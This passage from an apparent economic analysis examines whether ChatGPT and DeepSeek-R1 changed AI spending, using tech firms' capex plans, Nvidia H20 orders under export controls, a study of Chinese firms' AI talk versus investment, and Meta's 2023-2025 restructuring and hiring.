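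That range isn't an estimate of R1's effect, because the earlier forecasts were made about eleven weeks before its release. In those weeks, Amazon's spending reached $26.3 billion a quarter, OpenAI previewed o3 and Microsoft announced its $80 billion. If analysts who took all this into account would have expected 35% growth by 19 January, R1 could explain at most 5 of the 17 points. The surprise also measures what analysts didn't know about the companies' plans, rather than how those plans changed. If Alphabet's managers had settled on $75 billion in December, analysts would have been just as surprised in February.

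Comparing Meta with Alphabet shows little sign of a reaction either. Meta gave away its Llama models, so a better free model from DeepSeek threatened its position with developers more directly than it threatened Google's search business. If fear of R1 had driven the companies' spending plans, Meta's should have exceeded forecasts by more than Alphabet's, but they exceeded them by slightly less. This is only weak evidence against a race, because it covers just two companies and the quality of the forecasts is uncertain.

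The executives mostly gave customer demand as their reason. Jassy said Amazon was responding to "significant signals of demand", according to *Big Tech lines up over $300bn in AI spending for 2025*, a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times. Ashkenazi told investors that Google's cloud business had ended 2024 with more demand than capacity. Such statements help justify a large budget, but the companies had also made them before R1. In October, The Stack quoted Jassy as saying that nearly every company had less capacity than demand, mainly because of a chip shortage.

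Shareholders generally did not reward the announcements either. Alphabet's shares fell 8% the day after it reported slower cloud growth and higher spending, and Microsoft lost about $200 billion in market value after its results. Managers who wanted to calm investors after R1 would have done better to announce smaller budgets. Meta was the exception, and its shares rose because investors could see AI improving its advertising business.

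### Why cheaper AI could raise or lower demand for chips

In the week before Alphabet and Amazon reported, many observers were asking whether DeepSeek would make American companies spend less. The argument is simple. If a developer can train and run a good model with far fewer chips, the industry needs fewer chips. The argument on the other side is that people use more of a thing when it gets cheaper. Both follow from the same equation:

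chips needed = amount of AI use × chips per unit of use

If new methods cut the chips needed for each answer to a tenth, total demand for chips rises only if use grows more than tenfold. Economists call such a rise the Jevons paradox. Pichai expected it and, according to GeekWire, so did Jassy. Both were defending budgets that depended on it. On Alphabet's call in February, Pichai said falling costs would make more uses of AI feasible, and that reasoning models would speed up an existing shift of spending from training models to running them.

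Low figures for DeepSeek's training costs frightened investors. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, gives $5.576 million for training the model DeepSeek built R1 on, excluding earlier research and experiments, and about $294,000 for the later stage that taught it to reason. Estimates for American models were far higher: $79 million for GPT-4, $170 million for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model and $192 million for Google's first Gemini Ultra. Most of DeepSeek's figures came from the company itself, and the research firm SemiAnalysis questioned them.

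Even the Gemini estimate is only about 0.06% of the $320 billion that the four companies planned to spend in 2025. Cheaper final training runs could therefore directly save only a tiny part of their budgets. Most of the money had to go to other things, such as experiments and serving customers. The effect on chip demand depended much more on whether DeepSeek's methods also made models cheaper to run, and on what developers did with the savings. A laboratory that can train the same model for a tenth of the cost may well keep its budget and train a better one.

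A chip shortage would have hidden a moderate rise or fall in demand. Suppose customers want 120 chips for every 100 that factories can make. If R1 reduced demand by 10%, customers would want 108, and suppliers would still sell all 100. Waiting times or rents might drop, but sales and capital spending would not. If R1 raised demand, sales could not rise until factories expanded.

Taboga thinks more efficient AI increased total demand for computing rather than reducing it, an effect known as the Jevons paradox. NVIDIA's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes users' requests to many models, weekly use rose from 0.53 trillion tokens in the week of R1's release to 7.49 trillion a year later and 58 trillion in July 2026.

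These figures show that demand for chips didn't collapse as predicted, but they don't show that R1 increased it. NVIDIA's sales were already growing fast, and without R1 they might have risen by less or by more. OpenRouter's figures may also reflect its own success in attracting customers, and a token from a small model needs far fewer chips than one from a large model.

### How markets reacted to R1 and Kimi K3

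The most dramatic reaction to R1 was the fall in share prices on 27 January, when NVIDIA lost about $600 billion in market value. Shares in Deepwater's group of seven AI hardware companies fell by an average of 15%. By 7 February they had recovered only about a third of that loss, even though the companies' largest customers had just raised their spending plans.

Taboga, who works at Italy's central bank, compared the market reaction to DeepSeek-R1 with the reaction to Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026.

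| | R1: 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3: 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Semiconductor index (SOX) | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| NVIDIA | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| MiniMax (China) | – | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI (China) | – | −35.1% |

The broad indexes fell by almost the same amount both times, but different companies' shares fell most. In January 2025, NVIDIA fell sharply, while Meta and Amazon, two of its large customers, rose slightly. This is roughly what would happen if investors thought AI would need fewer chips. In July 2026, the biggest losers were two Chinese laboratories that sold similar models. Before Kimi K3, Zhipu AI had the highest-scoring open-weight model on one widely used index. Larger Chinese companies with many other businesses,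 such as Alibaba and Tencent, fell by less than 2%.

Taboga attributes this to price. R1 cost a small fraction of what o1 did, so its release showed how cheaply anyone could produce AI. Moonshot AI charged $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3, half the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but K3 used many more tokens than most models, so running a standard set of tests on it cost only 29% less than on the OpenAI model. Investors therefore learned from K3 that there was another strong supplier, not that the technology had become much cheaper.

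This explanation fits the pattern, but Taboga says the returns are "not estimates of causal effects". Both periods were during earnings season. In July 2026 investors were also revaluing chip companies generally, and the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again. Such news could have offset or added to the effect of a release, so Taboga does not treat the falls even as upper limits on that effect.

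An event study's results also depend on the dates it covers. The market fell a week after R1's release, and DeepSeek had already published the $5.576 million figure in a technical report dated 27 December. A study of only the release day would have missed the fall. Extending it to the whole week would have included the announcements of Stargate and of Meta's plan, both good news for NVIDIA. Taboga measures from closing price to closing price, so the January figures cover one day of trading and the July figures cover two.

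Share prices are also a poor guide to what companies will spend. They reflect the profits investors expect, and NVIDIA's profits could fall because of lower chip prices or new competitors even if its customers bought more chips. Investors may have sold NVIDIA shares on 27 January because they expected its largest customers to cut their 2025 budgets, but Alphabet and Amazon contradicted that expectation within ten days.

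### Spending after February 2025

The companies soon exceeded the spending plans they had announced that winter. Vanguard puts the largest cloud companies' capital expenditure at $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026, though the 2026 figure must include an estimate for the last months of the year. Vanguard's totals are close to the four companies' own, so the companies spent roughly $90 billion more in 2025 than they had planned in February. That is at least twice the amount by which their plans had surprised investors then. Meta, for example, spent $19.37 billion in the third quarter of 2025, an annual rate of about $77 billion, well above the $65 billion at the top of its January range.

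Lead times don't rule out R1 as a cause of this later increase, since servers ordered in February 2025 could have arrived by the autumn. But how much of 2025's spending needs a special explanation depends almost entirely on what we assume companies would have spent without R1.

| Assumed growth in 2025 without R1 | Spending that year | Left to explain |
|---|---|---|
| 23%, as investors expected in late 2024 | $296 billion | $120 billion |
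| 56%, the same as in 2024 | $377 billion | $39 billion |
| 70%, the trend since GPT-4 | $410 billion | $6 billion |

All three assumptions have faults. Investors had already underestimated the companies' plans. The 56% includes a rebound from weak spending in 2023. The 70% comes from an Epoch AI trend that includes 2025, so it would already include some of any increase that R1 caused. The estimates also leave out the possibility that R1 reduced spending. For example, if the companies would have spent $430 billion without R1, it reduced their spending by $14 billion.

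R1 could explain only part of the remainder, because other developments in 2025 could also have contributed, including better models from American developers and growing sales of AI services. By early 2026 the companies had plenty of commercial reasons to build. Amazon planned to invest about $200 billion that year, roughly twice its plan for 2025. Jassy cited strong demand for existing services and opportunities in AI, chips, robotics and satellites. Amazon's cloud business was growing by 24% a year, its fastest rate in 13 quarters.

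R1 may have contributed to that demand. It made a cheap reasoning model available to anyone, and such models use many more tokens to answer a question. On OpenRouter, weekly use of closed models from the four leading American laboratories grew almost fortyfold between January 2025 and July 2026, while their share of the total fell from 64% to 23%. Open models and smaller developers supplied the rest, and generating those tokens also requires chips. If R1 raised American companies' spending, it more likely did so through new customers of this kind than through fear of DeepSeek.

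## Chinese companies after ChatGPT and DeepSeek-R1

After ChatGPT's release, Chinese companies whose talk about AI already exceeded their investment in it talked about it even more, while their investment slipped relative to that of other companies (Wen and Guo, 2026). *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* reports this result from a difference-in-differences analysis of companies listed in mainland China, with a full sample of about 2,300 companies from 2018 to mid-2025. The study scores talk and investment separately, which makes it possible to test whether one follows the other.

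### How the study measured talk and investment

The talk score starts with how often a company's reports and investor presentations use any of 142 AI terms, such as "neural network" and "computing power". Qwen-VL, an AI model that reads images and text, then compares the charts with the text around them. It gives a score near 0 if a chart supports the text with specifics, such as a measured accuracy, and near 1 if grand claims appear beside a generic picture.

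talk score = frequency of AI terms × (1 + exaggeration)

Exaggeration can therefore at most double a company's score. The model's ratings had a correlation of 0.81 with human ratings of the same 500 documents.

The investment score combines the share of a company's new patents that are full invention patents, the software and data it records as assets relative to its revenue, and the share of its pay that goes to technical staff. It doesn't count data centers or chips.

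Wen and Guo defined the exposed group as companies that, before 2022, had persistently ranked in the top 30% of their industry for talk and the bottom half for investment. They compared these companies with the others in the same industries. After ChatGPT, the exposed companies' talk score rose by 0.385 standard deviations relative to the comparison group, and their investment score fell by 0.215. If the scores followed a bell curve, changes of that size would move a company from the 50th percentile to about the 65th for talk and the 41st for investment.

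The investment result doesn't show that any company cut its investment, because Wen and Guo rescale both scores every quarter so that the average company scores zero. The coefficient would still be negative if every company had invested more after ChatGPT but the exposed ones had raised their investment least.

### Whether ChatGPT caused the change

Wen and Guo call the result clear causal evidence that companies deliberately exaggerate when a new topic attracts attention. The way they chose the exposed group helps their case, because companies picked for extreme scores usually drift back toward the average. That drift would have reduced the companies' talk and raised their investment, but the opposite happened. Wen and Guo also report no significant difference between the groups' trends before ChatGPT.

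But ChatGPT reached both groups on the same day, so the comparison can show only that two kinds of company behaved differently afterward. The period after the release also covers ten quarters, from early 2023 to mid-2025, including the releases of GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 and anything else that affected Chinese businesses in those years. The study finds a wider gap between talk and investment at companies that have trouble raising money. If credit became harder to get in 2023, those companies might have invested less even without ChatGPT.

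Another problem is that invention patents typically take more than a year to pass examination, so most of those granted in 2023 came from work done before ChatGPT. This kind of regression also can't show that managers acted deliberately.

The study found that companies that exaggerated about AI had also promoted blockchain and the metaverse unusually heavily between 2017 and 2021, but showed no sign of related business afterward. They would therefore probably have promoted something else if ChatGPT had not appeared.

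Data on ordinary listed companies reveal little about AI developers. Wen and Guo's sample leaves out software and IT companies, because AI is part of their core business, and also Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, which list their shares outside mainland China. Mentioning AI in an annual report takes a manufacturer almost no effort, while a developer has to release a model that people can test.

Wen and Guo's results still give a reason for caution about using companies' statements as evidence. Companies that talked more about AI invested more on average, but when Wen and Guo followed the same company over time, how much it had talked about AI in the previous four quarters barely predicted its investment. Among companies that had trouble raising money, more talk was followed by slightly less investment.

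### Ernie Bot and the models that followed

Baidu, which runs China's leading search engine, was in a similar position to Google. It had been publishing language models called ERNIE since 2019, and in December 2021 it unveiled one with 260 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. On 7 February 2023, the day after Google announced Bard, Baidu confirmed that it was preparing a chatbot. It presented Ernie Bot on 16 March using recorded demonstrations, and its shares fell sharply during the event. Its chief executive, Robin Li, admitted that the product wasn't perfect and said Baidu was launching it because of market demand.

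Other Chinese developers also had large models before ChatGPT.

| Developer | Earlier large model | Chatbot or chat model | Days after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu AI | GLM-130B, August 2022 | ChatGLM-6B, 14 March 2023 | 104 |
| Baidu | ERNIE 3.0 Titan, December 2021 | Ernie Bot, 16 March 2023 | 106 |
| Alibaba | M6, 2021 | Tongyi Qianwen, 11 April 2023 | 132 |
| Tencent | Hunyuan, 2022 | Hunyuan chatbot, 7 September 2023 | 281 |

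Three and a half months is long enough to adapt an existing language model for conversation, but hardly long enough to order chips and train a large new one. ChatGPT very probably led Baidu to launch a chatbot sooner, as Li's explanation suggests, but we can't calculate how many days sooner without a launch date that Baidu had planned before November 2022.

The date of public access is even less useful, because it mostly reflects the regulators' timetable. Baidu first limited Ernie Bot to invited users and business customers, then opened it to everyone on 31 August 2023, 274 days after ChatGPT's release. China's rules for generative AI services had taken effect on 15 August, and several other developers opened their chatbots on the same day as Baidu.

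New companies are better evidence that ChatGPT increased total effort. Entrepreneurs founded Moonshot AI and Baichuan in the months after ChatGPT, and investors gave them money that might otherwise have gone elsewhere, though many of their engineers came from existing AI groups. ChatGPT may also have prompted the hedge fund High-Flyer to set up DeepSeek as a separate AI company in 2023, but High-Flyer had already built a cluster of about 10,000 NVIDIA A100 chips.

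### Chip orders in 2023

In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of NVIDIA chips. According to Data Center Dynamics, $1 billion of this was for delivery in 2023, including about 100,000 A800 chips, and $4 billion was for 2024. The amount due in 2023 was about 3% of the estimated $32 billion that buyers worldwide spent on AI chips that year.

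Inquirer's *China's internet giants order $5 billion of Nvidia chips* (2023) attributes the orders to generative AI, which fits a reaction to ChatGPT. But according to the same Financial Times report, the companies also ordered the chips because they feared that the United States would soon stop NVIDIA from selling them any at all.

American export controls have barred NVIDIA's most advanced chips from China since 2022, so NVIDIA designed weaker versions that stayed within the limits. The A800, an A100 with slower connections between chips, went on sale in November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released. The US government banned its export to China in 2023, along with a similar version of the H100, according to heise's *Chinese companies order more H20 chips from Nvidia for DeepSeek*. NVIDIA then designed the H20 for the Chinese market, and in April 2025 the government began requiring a license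 to export that chip too.

Export controls are a serious confounder for both episodes, because a buyer who expects a ban has a reason to order early whatever rivals release. Buyers in 2023 were right to fear a ban, since the one on the A800 took effect that autumn, before any of the $4 billion of chips for 2024 were due.

*Web Giants Spend Big Each Year, Nvidia Says* (Qian, 2023) reported NVIDIA's reply that internet and cloud companies spend billions of dollars a year on data center equipment and often order many months ahead, which suggests that the orders might not be unusual. Without figures for the four companies' 2022 orders, we cannot tell how much of the $5 billion was new.

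### H20 orders after DeepSeek-R1

On 25 February 2025, five weeks after R1's release, Reuters' *Nvidia's H20 chip orders jump as Chinese firms adopt DeepSeek's AI models* cited six people who said demand for DeepSeek's models was driving up H20 orders. Two of them said Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had "significantly increased" their orders, but nobody gave amounts. Reuters added that the threat of new controls could also be a factor.

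Later reports gave amounts for the orders but put more emphasis on export controls. MT Newswires' *Chinese Companies Ordered $16 Billion of Nvidia Chips in First 3 Months* (2025) relayed a report from The Information that Chinese companies had ordered at least $16 billion of H20s to get ahead of a possible ban. Potkin and Mo, in *Nvidia kept some China customers in the dark*, put the orders since the start of the year at $18 billion. According to Nikkei Asia, the three largest buyers had been preparing for a cut-off since 2024, before R1 existed. They asked NVIDIA for about one million H20s, roughly a year's supply, as soon as possible, ideally by the end of May.

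Asking for a year's supply within months is a clear case of pull-forward. Analysts estimated that NVIDIA had shipped about one million H20s in 2024, for more than $12 billion. If the $16 billion in orders reflected only what customers needed that quarter, their needs had risen to more than five times the 2024 quarterly average. The companies were much more likely ordering for later. Some advance ordering is normal, and Potkin and Mo report that large cloud companies were still expecting H20 deliveries through the end of the year. If buyers usually order much of their annual supply in the first quarter, then $18 billion is better compared with the whole of 2024, and the increase is at most about 50%.

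The best evidence that DeepSeek had an effect comes from smaller customers. A source at one of China's largest server makers told Reuters that healthcare and education companies were buying servers that came with DeepSeek's models and H20 chips. Previously, only wealthy financial and telecoms companies had bought AI servers. These new buyers had little reason to hoard chips, and they wanted DeepSeek's models in particular. But the source gave no numbers, and such customers may account for a small part of total purchases.

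heise goes further and suggests that R1 turned the tide for a chip that Chinese companies had at first rejected. The estimate of one million sales in 2024 makes that hard to believe, since demand must have recovered well before January 2025.

Deliveries rose much less than orders. NVIDIA (2025) sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter that began on 27 January, before the license requirement of 9 April stopped shipments. That is well above the 2024 average of about $3 billion a quarter, but far below the value of the orders. NVIDIA was unable to ship a further $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion in sales in the next. Buyers had probably ordered some of the $4.6 billion before R1, given lead times, although NVIDIA had enough stock to fill some orders quickly.

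Chen, in *Tencent, Alibaba buy Nvidia GPUs from ByteDance stockpile, report says*, relays a report by the Chinese business outlet Caijing that ByteDance had stockpiled about 100 billion yuan ($13.7 billion) of chips and sold some to Tencent and Alibaba. The reported stockpile is worth more than 80% of all H20 sales in 2024 and early 2025, so it probably includes other chips or orders that NVIDIA never filled. But if ByteDance could spare chips for competitors, it had bought more than it needed at the time.

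### Alibaba's 380 billion yuan

Alibaba announced the largest Chinese spending plan of that winter. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, outlined the plan on an earnings call on 20 February 2025, a month after R1's release (TechNode, 2025). Four days later, the company said it would spend at least 380 billion yuan ($53 billion) on cloud computing and AI infrastructure over three years, more than it had spent on them in the previous decade (Alibaba, 2025).

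The announcement does not mention DeepSeek. It cites surging demand for AI hosting and traces the strategy to a May 2024 shareholder letter. EqualOcean's *Alibaba Announces CNY 380 Bn Investment in Cloud and AI* quotes Wu as saying that the explosion of AI had far exceeded expectations, which could include R1. Politics may have affected the timing. Fortune (2025) noted that the announcement came a week after Alibaba's co-founder Jack Ma was seen meeting President Xi Jinping, following years of government pressure on the technology industry. Alibaba had also made a similar promise without a rival's breakthrough to prompt it. Fortune (2020) reported in April of that year that the company planned to invest 200 billion yuan in cloud infrastructure over three years.

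Alibaba's spending had jumped before R1 was released. In the quarter ending 31 December 2024, the company spent 31.4 billion yuan on property and equipment other than offices, up from 7.3 billion a year earlier. How much the plan added depends on which earlier rate of spending Alibaba would have continued without it.

| Rate continued for three years | Total | Left to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Average for April–December 2024 (20.1 billion yuan a quarter) | 241 billion yuan | 139 billion yuan |
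| October–December 2024 alone (31.4 billion yuan a quarter) | 376 billion yuan | 4 billion yuan |

The higher rate is probably closer to what managers had in mind in January, since data center projects last for years. But one quarter can be unusual, especially if Alibaba was already stocking up on chips. Both rates include some spending outside AI and cloud computing, so the true increase could be larger than either row shows.

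Actual spending supports the higher rate for the first year. The quarterly figures below come from Alibaba, KrASIA and, for the latest quarter, *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026).

| Quarter | Capital expenditure (billion yuan) |
|---|---|
| October–December 2024 | 31.8 |
| April–June 2025 | 38.7 |
| July–September 2025 | 31.5 |
| October–December 2025 | 29.0 |
| January–March 2026 | 26.9 |
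| April–June 2026 | 67.7 |
| July–September 2026 | 50.5 |

From April 2025 to March 2026, Alibaba spent 126.1 billion yuan, slightly less than the 127.1 billion it would have spent over four quarters at its late-2024 rate. Spending had probably dipped in January to March 2025, the first quarter after R1. Yicai's *Alibaba’s Quarterly Profit Halves on Heavy AI Investment, Consumer Subsidies* reports about 120 billion yuan of AI and cloud spending over the four quarters to September 2025, which leaves only about 18 billion for that quarter after subtracting the other three.

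These figures don't rule out an effect from R1, because the H20 restrictions may have stopped Alibaba from spending as much as it wanted. The big increase came more than a year later. According to KrASIA, Alibaba attributed it to AI infrastructure, including more ordinary processors, and to higher component prices and the timing of purchases.

Export controls can also reduce spending. 饶 reports that in November 2026 Wu said changes in computing policy around the world might lead Alibaba to lower its long-term goals for computing capacity and its total investment. Buyers who expect a ban place orders earlier, but they have less to buy once it takes effect.

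### Separating demand from stockpiling

Analysts could separate stockpiling from increased demand for computing power by comparing Chinese companies' orders for chips under threat of a ban with their orders for chips they could count on buying later. If R1 made the companies want more computing power, orders for both should rise. If they were only stockpiling, orders should rise mainly for the threatened chips. Suppose that after R1, orders for the threatened H20 rose by 150% and orders for AI chips made by China's Huawei rose by 40%. The difference-in-differences estimate of stockpiling would be 110 percentage points, and the 40% would be a rough measure of the increase in demand.

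Huawei's chips are an imperfect comparison, because a company worried about losing the H20 might order Huawei's chips as insurance. Huawei also couldn't expand production quickly, which would affect deliveries more than orders. Orders by the same companies for data centers outside China would avoid the supply problem, but the United States could restrict those too. It would also be useful to check how soon buyers switched on their H20s, since customers who need computing power install chips when they arrive, while stockpilers may leave them in a warehouse.

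If R1's success made American officials more eager to restrict the H20, then some of the stockpiling was an effect of R1, though it had nothing to do with demand for DeepSeek's models. Even with perfect order data, analysts would have to decide whether to count it.

The public data are too coarse for any of these comparisons. NVIDIA reported H20 sales for early 2025 because it had to explain its losses, but it does not publish orders by chip, customer and week. Huawei does not publish comparable order figures for its AI chips. The $18 billion total includes orders from the first 19 days of January, before DeepSeek released R1.

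## Meta's teams and hiring from 2023 to 2025

Staff totals are easier to find than chip orders because large companies publish them, but they show little about who is working on what. Meta's headcount, for example, fell by 23% in the first nine months of 2023, yet that February the company set up a new group to build generative AI products. In 2025 it hired some of the most sought-after researchers in the industry, then cut about 600 jobs from the same AI organization four months later.

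### The new group and the layoffs of 2023

Zuckerberg announced the generative AI group on 27 February 2023, 89 days after ChatGPT's release. Barinka (2023), in *Meta’s Mark Zuckerberg goes big in the chatbot wars*, reported that it would bring together dozens of employees from teams across the company. The group's head, Ahmad Al-Dahle, answered to Meta's chief product officer. According to Axios' *Meta revamps AI unit to get generative tech into products* (2023), the group's job was to take models that Meta's researchers were already developing and put them sooner into products such as Instagram and Facebook. Researchers on longer-term projects stayed outside the group.

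Meta reallocated existing staff to work closer to its products, much as Google reassigned teams that winter. The announcement contains no evidence that Meta added researchers or sped up their work.

The company as a whole was shrinking quickly.

| Date | Meta's headcount |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2022 | About 87,000 |
| 31 December 2022 | 86,482 |
| 31 March 2023 | 77,114 |
| 30 September 2023 | 66,185 |

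Meta's headcount figures lag behind its decisions. The total for the end of 2022 still included most of the 11,000 people laid off that November. Nearly all of them had left by the end of March 2023, according to Meta (2023). An event study using these figures would therefore show Meta losing 11% of its staff in the first full quarter after ChatGPT's release, although Meta had decided on the cuts before the release.

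Meta announced about 10,000 more layoffs in March 2023, which ChatGPT could in principle have influenced. Fortune (2023) instead attributes them to slowing advertising revenue, higher interest rates, shareholders' dislike of Meta's spending on the metaverse (its virtual-reality project), and a 28% increase in staff in the year to September 2022. In the layoff announcement, Zuckerberg called AI "our single largest investment". He may have wanted to protect AI from the cuts, but the headcount figures can't confirm this, because the new group, if it had 60 members, made up less than 0.1% of Meta's staff.

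Research budgets aren't much more helpful. Meta's research and development costs rose by 9% in the first nine months of 2023, to $28.0 billion, but that total includes $1.3 billion of restructuring costs such as severance pay. Without those, the increase was about $1.1 billion, or 4%. Reality Labs, the metaverse division, could account for almost all of that increase, since its costs excluding restructuring grew by nearly the same amount. There is no sign that Meta cut metaverse spending to pay for generative AI.

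The mix of staff may have changed more than the total. In October 2023 Meta told investors that it had hired fewer people than planned and expected to add staff in priority areas in 2024, shifting its workforce toward "higher-cost technical roles". If a company lays off recruiters and office managers while hiring engineers, its total headcount reflects only the net change. Having fewer staff may not mean slower work, either. Zuckerberg said that after the first layoffs "many things have gone faster", according to WHYY's *Facebook parent Meta slashes 10,000 jobs in its ‘Year of Efficiency’*. But he was announcing more layoffs at the time, which gave him an incentive to believe this.

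### War rooms and Llama 4

Meta's first reported response to DeepSeek-R1 also used existing staff. On 26 January 2025, six days after R1's release, The Information reported that Meta had formed four "war rooms" of engineers to study DeepSeek. According to *Meta is reportedly scrambling ‘war rooms’ of engineers* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), two of the teams were to work out how DeepSeek had made its models so cheap to train and run. The third was to find out what data DeepSeek had used, and the fourth was to consider redesigning Meta's Llama models to be more like DeepSeek's. Mathew Oldham, Meta's director of AI infrastructure, had reportedly told colleagues that DeepSeek's newest model could outperform the next version of Llama.

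The description of the teams' work came from one anonymous employee, who did not say how many engineers took part or for how long. Meta replied that it had regularly evaluated all competing models since forming its generative AI group. If so, some of these engineers would have been studying R1 anyway, and Meta moved fewer engineers to new work than the four new teams suggest.

The war rooms could still have improved Meta's models on the same budget, but the next Llama offers little evidence that they did. Zuckerberg had said it could come out in "early 2025", and Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April, 75 days after R1. His forecast was too vague to show whether R1 sped up or delayed the release. The model was also a disappointment, although Meta had probably done most of the work on it before the engineers had any findings.

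### The hiring of 2025

Meta turned to outsiders in June.

| Date in 2025 | Event | Days after R1 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 January | Zuckerberg announces a spending plan that includes more AI hires | 4 |
| 26 January | The Information reports the war rooms | 6 |
| 5 April | Meta releases Llama 4 | 75 |
| June | Meta agrees to buy 49% of Scale AI | At least 132 |
| 27 June | Four OpenAI researchers sign on | 158 |
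| 30 June | Zuckerberg announces Meta Superintelligence Labs | 161 |
| 20 August | Fortune reports another reorganization | 212 |
| 22 October | Meta cuts about 600 jobs in its AI organization | 275 |

Scale AI prepares training data for AI developers. Meta paid $14.3 billion for its stake in the company, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta as part of the deal, according to eWeek's *Meta's New Superintelligence Division*. Wang became Meta's first chief AI officer and head of the new labs, according to Zuckerberg's memo to staff (Fortune, 2025). The labs' stated goal is superintelligence, or AI that surpasses human intelligence.

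The organization mostly combined existing groups, namely the teams building Llama, the product teams and FAIR, Meta's long-standing research group. It added one new unit to develop the next generation of models, according to Fortune (2025). eWeek lists 11 recruits from the memo besides Wang and Nat Friedman, the former head of GitHub who was to lead the labs with him. Seven came from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind, and one each from Anthropic and the start-up Sesame. *Meta taps four OpenAI researchers for Superintelligence team* (Gurman and Wagner, 2025) had named four of these recruits two days earlier. One of the four, Shengjia Zhao, had worked on the original ChatGPT and became the labs' chief scientist in July, according to *Meta says OpenAI hire is superintelligence group chief scientist* (Wagner, 2025).

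The best-known figure from that summer, $100 million, is also the least certain. Altman said in June that Meta had offered his employees that amount, which Reuters' *Zuckerberg's Meta Superintelligence Labs poaches top AI talent in Silicon Valley* (2025) describes as bonuses. He was a competitor trying to keep his staff, and he was describing offers rather than payments. Fortune (2025) points out that he had also said Zuckerberg's offers had failed, shortly before four of his researchers left for Meta. His figure shows roughly how high he thought the bidding had gone, but multiplying it by the number of recruits wouldn't give a reliable estimate of Meta's spending.

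### Three explanations for the hiring

DeepSeek's success, Llama 4's weakness and a longer-term plan could each explain Meta's hiring in 2025, but each explanation implies different timing and different kinds of recruits.

| Explanation | When hiring should jump | Whom Meta should want |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's success | From February | Experts in training and running models cheaply |
| Llama 4's weakness | In the months after April | New leaders, and people who had built better models elsewhere |
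| A longer plan | Steadily, as new data centers open | Staff of many kinds who can use the added computing power |

The timing fits Llama 4 best. Zuckerberg announced the labs 86 days after its release, almost the same interval as between ChatGPT's release and the announcement of the 2023 group. Recruiting senior people and negotiating a $14.3 billion deal take weeks or months, so he probably began in the spring. In the memo, he wrote that he had spent "the past few months" meeting candidates. A search that began in February could also have ended in June, so the dates don't rule out DeepSeek. But Meta's only known response in the first weeks after R1's release was to reassign its own engineers.

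The choice of people also suggests that Meta was reacting to Llama 4. Meta put outsiders in charge of the teams that had built it, as one would expect after a failure. Most of the recruits came from the American companies whose models were ahead of Meta's. Some also had the skills needed to respond to DeepSeek. Hongyu Ren, for example, had helped create o3-mini, according to the memo. Nobody on the list came from DeepSeek, but this is weak evidence because an American company would have had trouble hiring there.

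According to Reuters, Llama 4's poor reception and the departure of senior staff let Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek gain momentum. The departures complicate the count, because some of the recruits may have replaced people who had left. Reuters repeated the link to Llama 4 in *Top AI Talent Poached by Meta in Zuckerberg Quest for Superintelligence* (2025), but as background to a list of names, and it offered no evidence about what Zuckerberg was thinking.

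A long-term plan better explains why Meta was willing to pay so much. Its capital spending had more than doubled since 2023, and Zuckerberg had promised more AI hires in January, before Llama 4 came out. Even paying 44 people $100 million each would have totaled $4.4 billion, only about 7% of the capital spending Meta planned for 2025. But a steady plan doesn't explain the burst of hiring in June, and it fits poorly with the repeated restructuring. Fortune (2025) reported in August that Wang was already reorganizing the labs, which by then had thousands of staff.

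The explanations also overlap. Llama 4 might have disappointed people less if DeepSeek had not already given away a strong model, R1, and in that case R1 contributed to the hiring. Even without R1, developers would have compared Llama 4 with the newest models from OpenAI and Google. Most likely, Llama 4's reception determined when the hiring happened, Meta's spending plan made the prices acceptable, and DeepSeek added to the pressure. Records of when Zuckerberg first approached Wang and the OpenAI researchers would test this. If he approached them in February, DeepSeek would be a much more likely cause.

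### Why moving researchers may add nothing to the total

When seven researchers leave OpenAI for Meta, the total number of researchers in the industry stays the same. A difference-in-differences estimate that used OpenAI as the comparison group would count each of them twice, once as a gain for Meta and once as a loss for OpenAI. The same double counting would occur with scarce chips.

Hiring data are not enough to determine whether the seven researchers' move from OpenAI to Meta sped up AI development overall, because that depends on what happens afterwards. OpenAI may replace them with people from universities or other industries, which would increase the total number of researchers at AI companies. At Meta, the seven may achieve more with greater computing power, or bring methods that save their new colleagues months of work. But their old projects may stall, and they may spend their first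 year rebuilding what they had already built at OpenAI.

Higher pay is equally ambiguous. OpenAI responded to the departures by "recalibrating" what it paid, according to Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Reveals Meta Superintelligence Labs*. If it gave raises to researchers who then stayed in the same jobs, spending on AI research rose but the amount of research did not. High pay may eventually draw more people into the field, but training a researcher takes years. The $14.3 billion for Scale AI is similarly ambiguous, because it bought a share of a company that was already supplying data to several developers.

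A leaked, unverified list suggests that about 33 of the new team's 44 members in July came from three other AI companies. Neowin's *Meta's Superintelligence team staffed by 50% Chinese talent, 40% ex-OpenAI* gives the shares as 40% from OpenAI, 20% from DeepMind and 15% from Scale. The OpenAI share implies about 18 people, but *What’s really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs* puts the number at up to 10. The same article reports that two researchers who had supposedly left the core group, TBD Lab, had never started there, and that one of Meta's directors had gone to OpenAI. Counts based on hiring news therefore need to be checked against who started and who stayed.

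The October cuts fell mainly on Meta's older research, product and infrastructure teams and spared TBD Lab. Meta cut more than ten times as many jobs as there were names on the leaked list. It was concentrating on its most advanced models, which may have hurt long-term research. An analyst who tracked only the size of the AI organization would wrongly conclude that Meta was retreating.

### What job advertisements show

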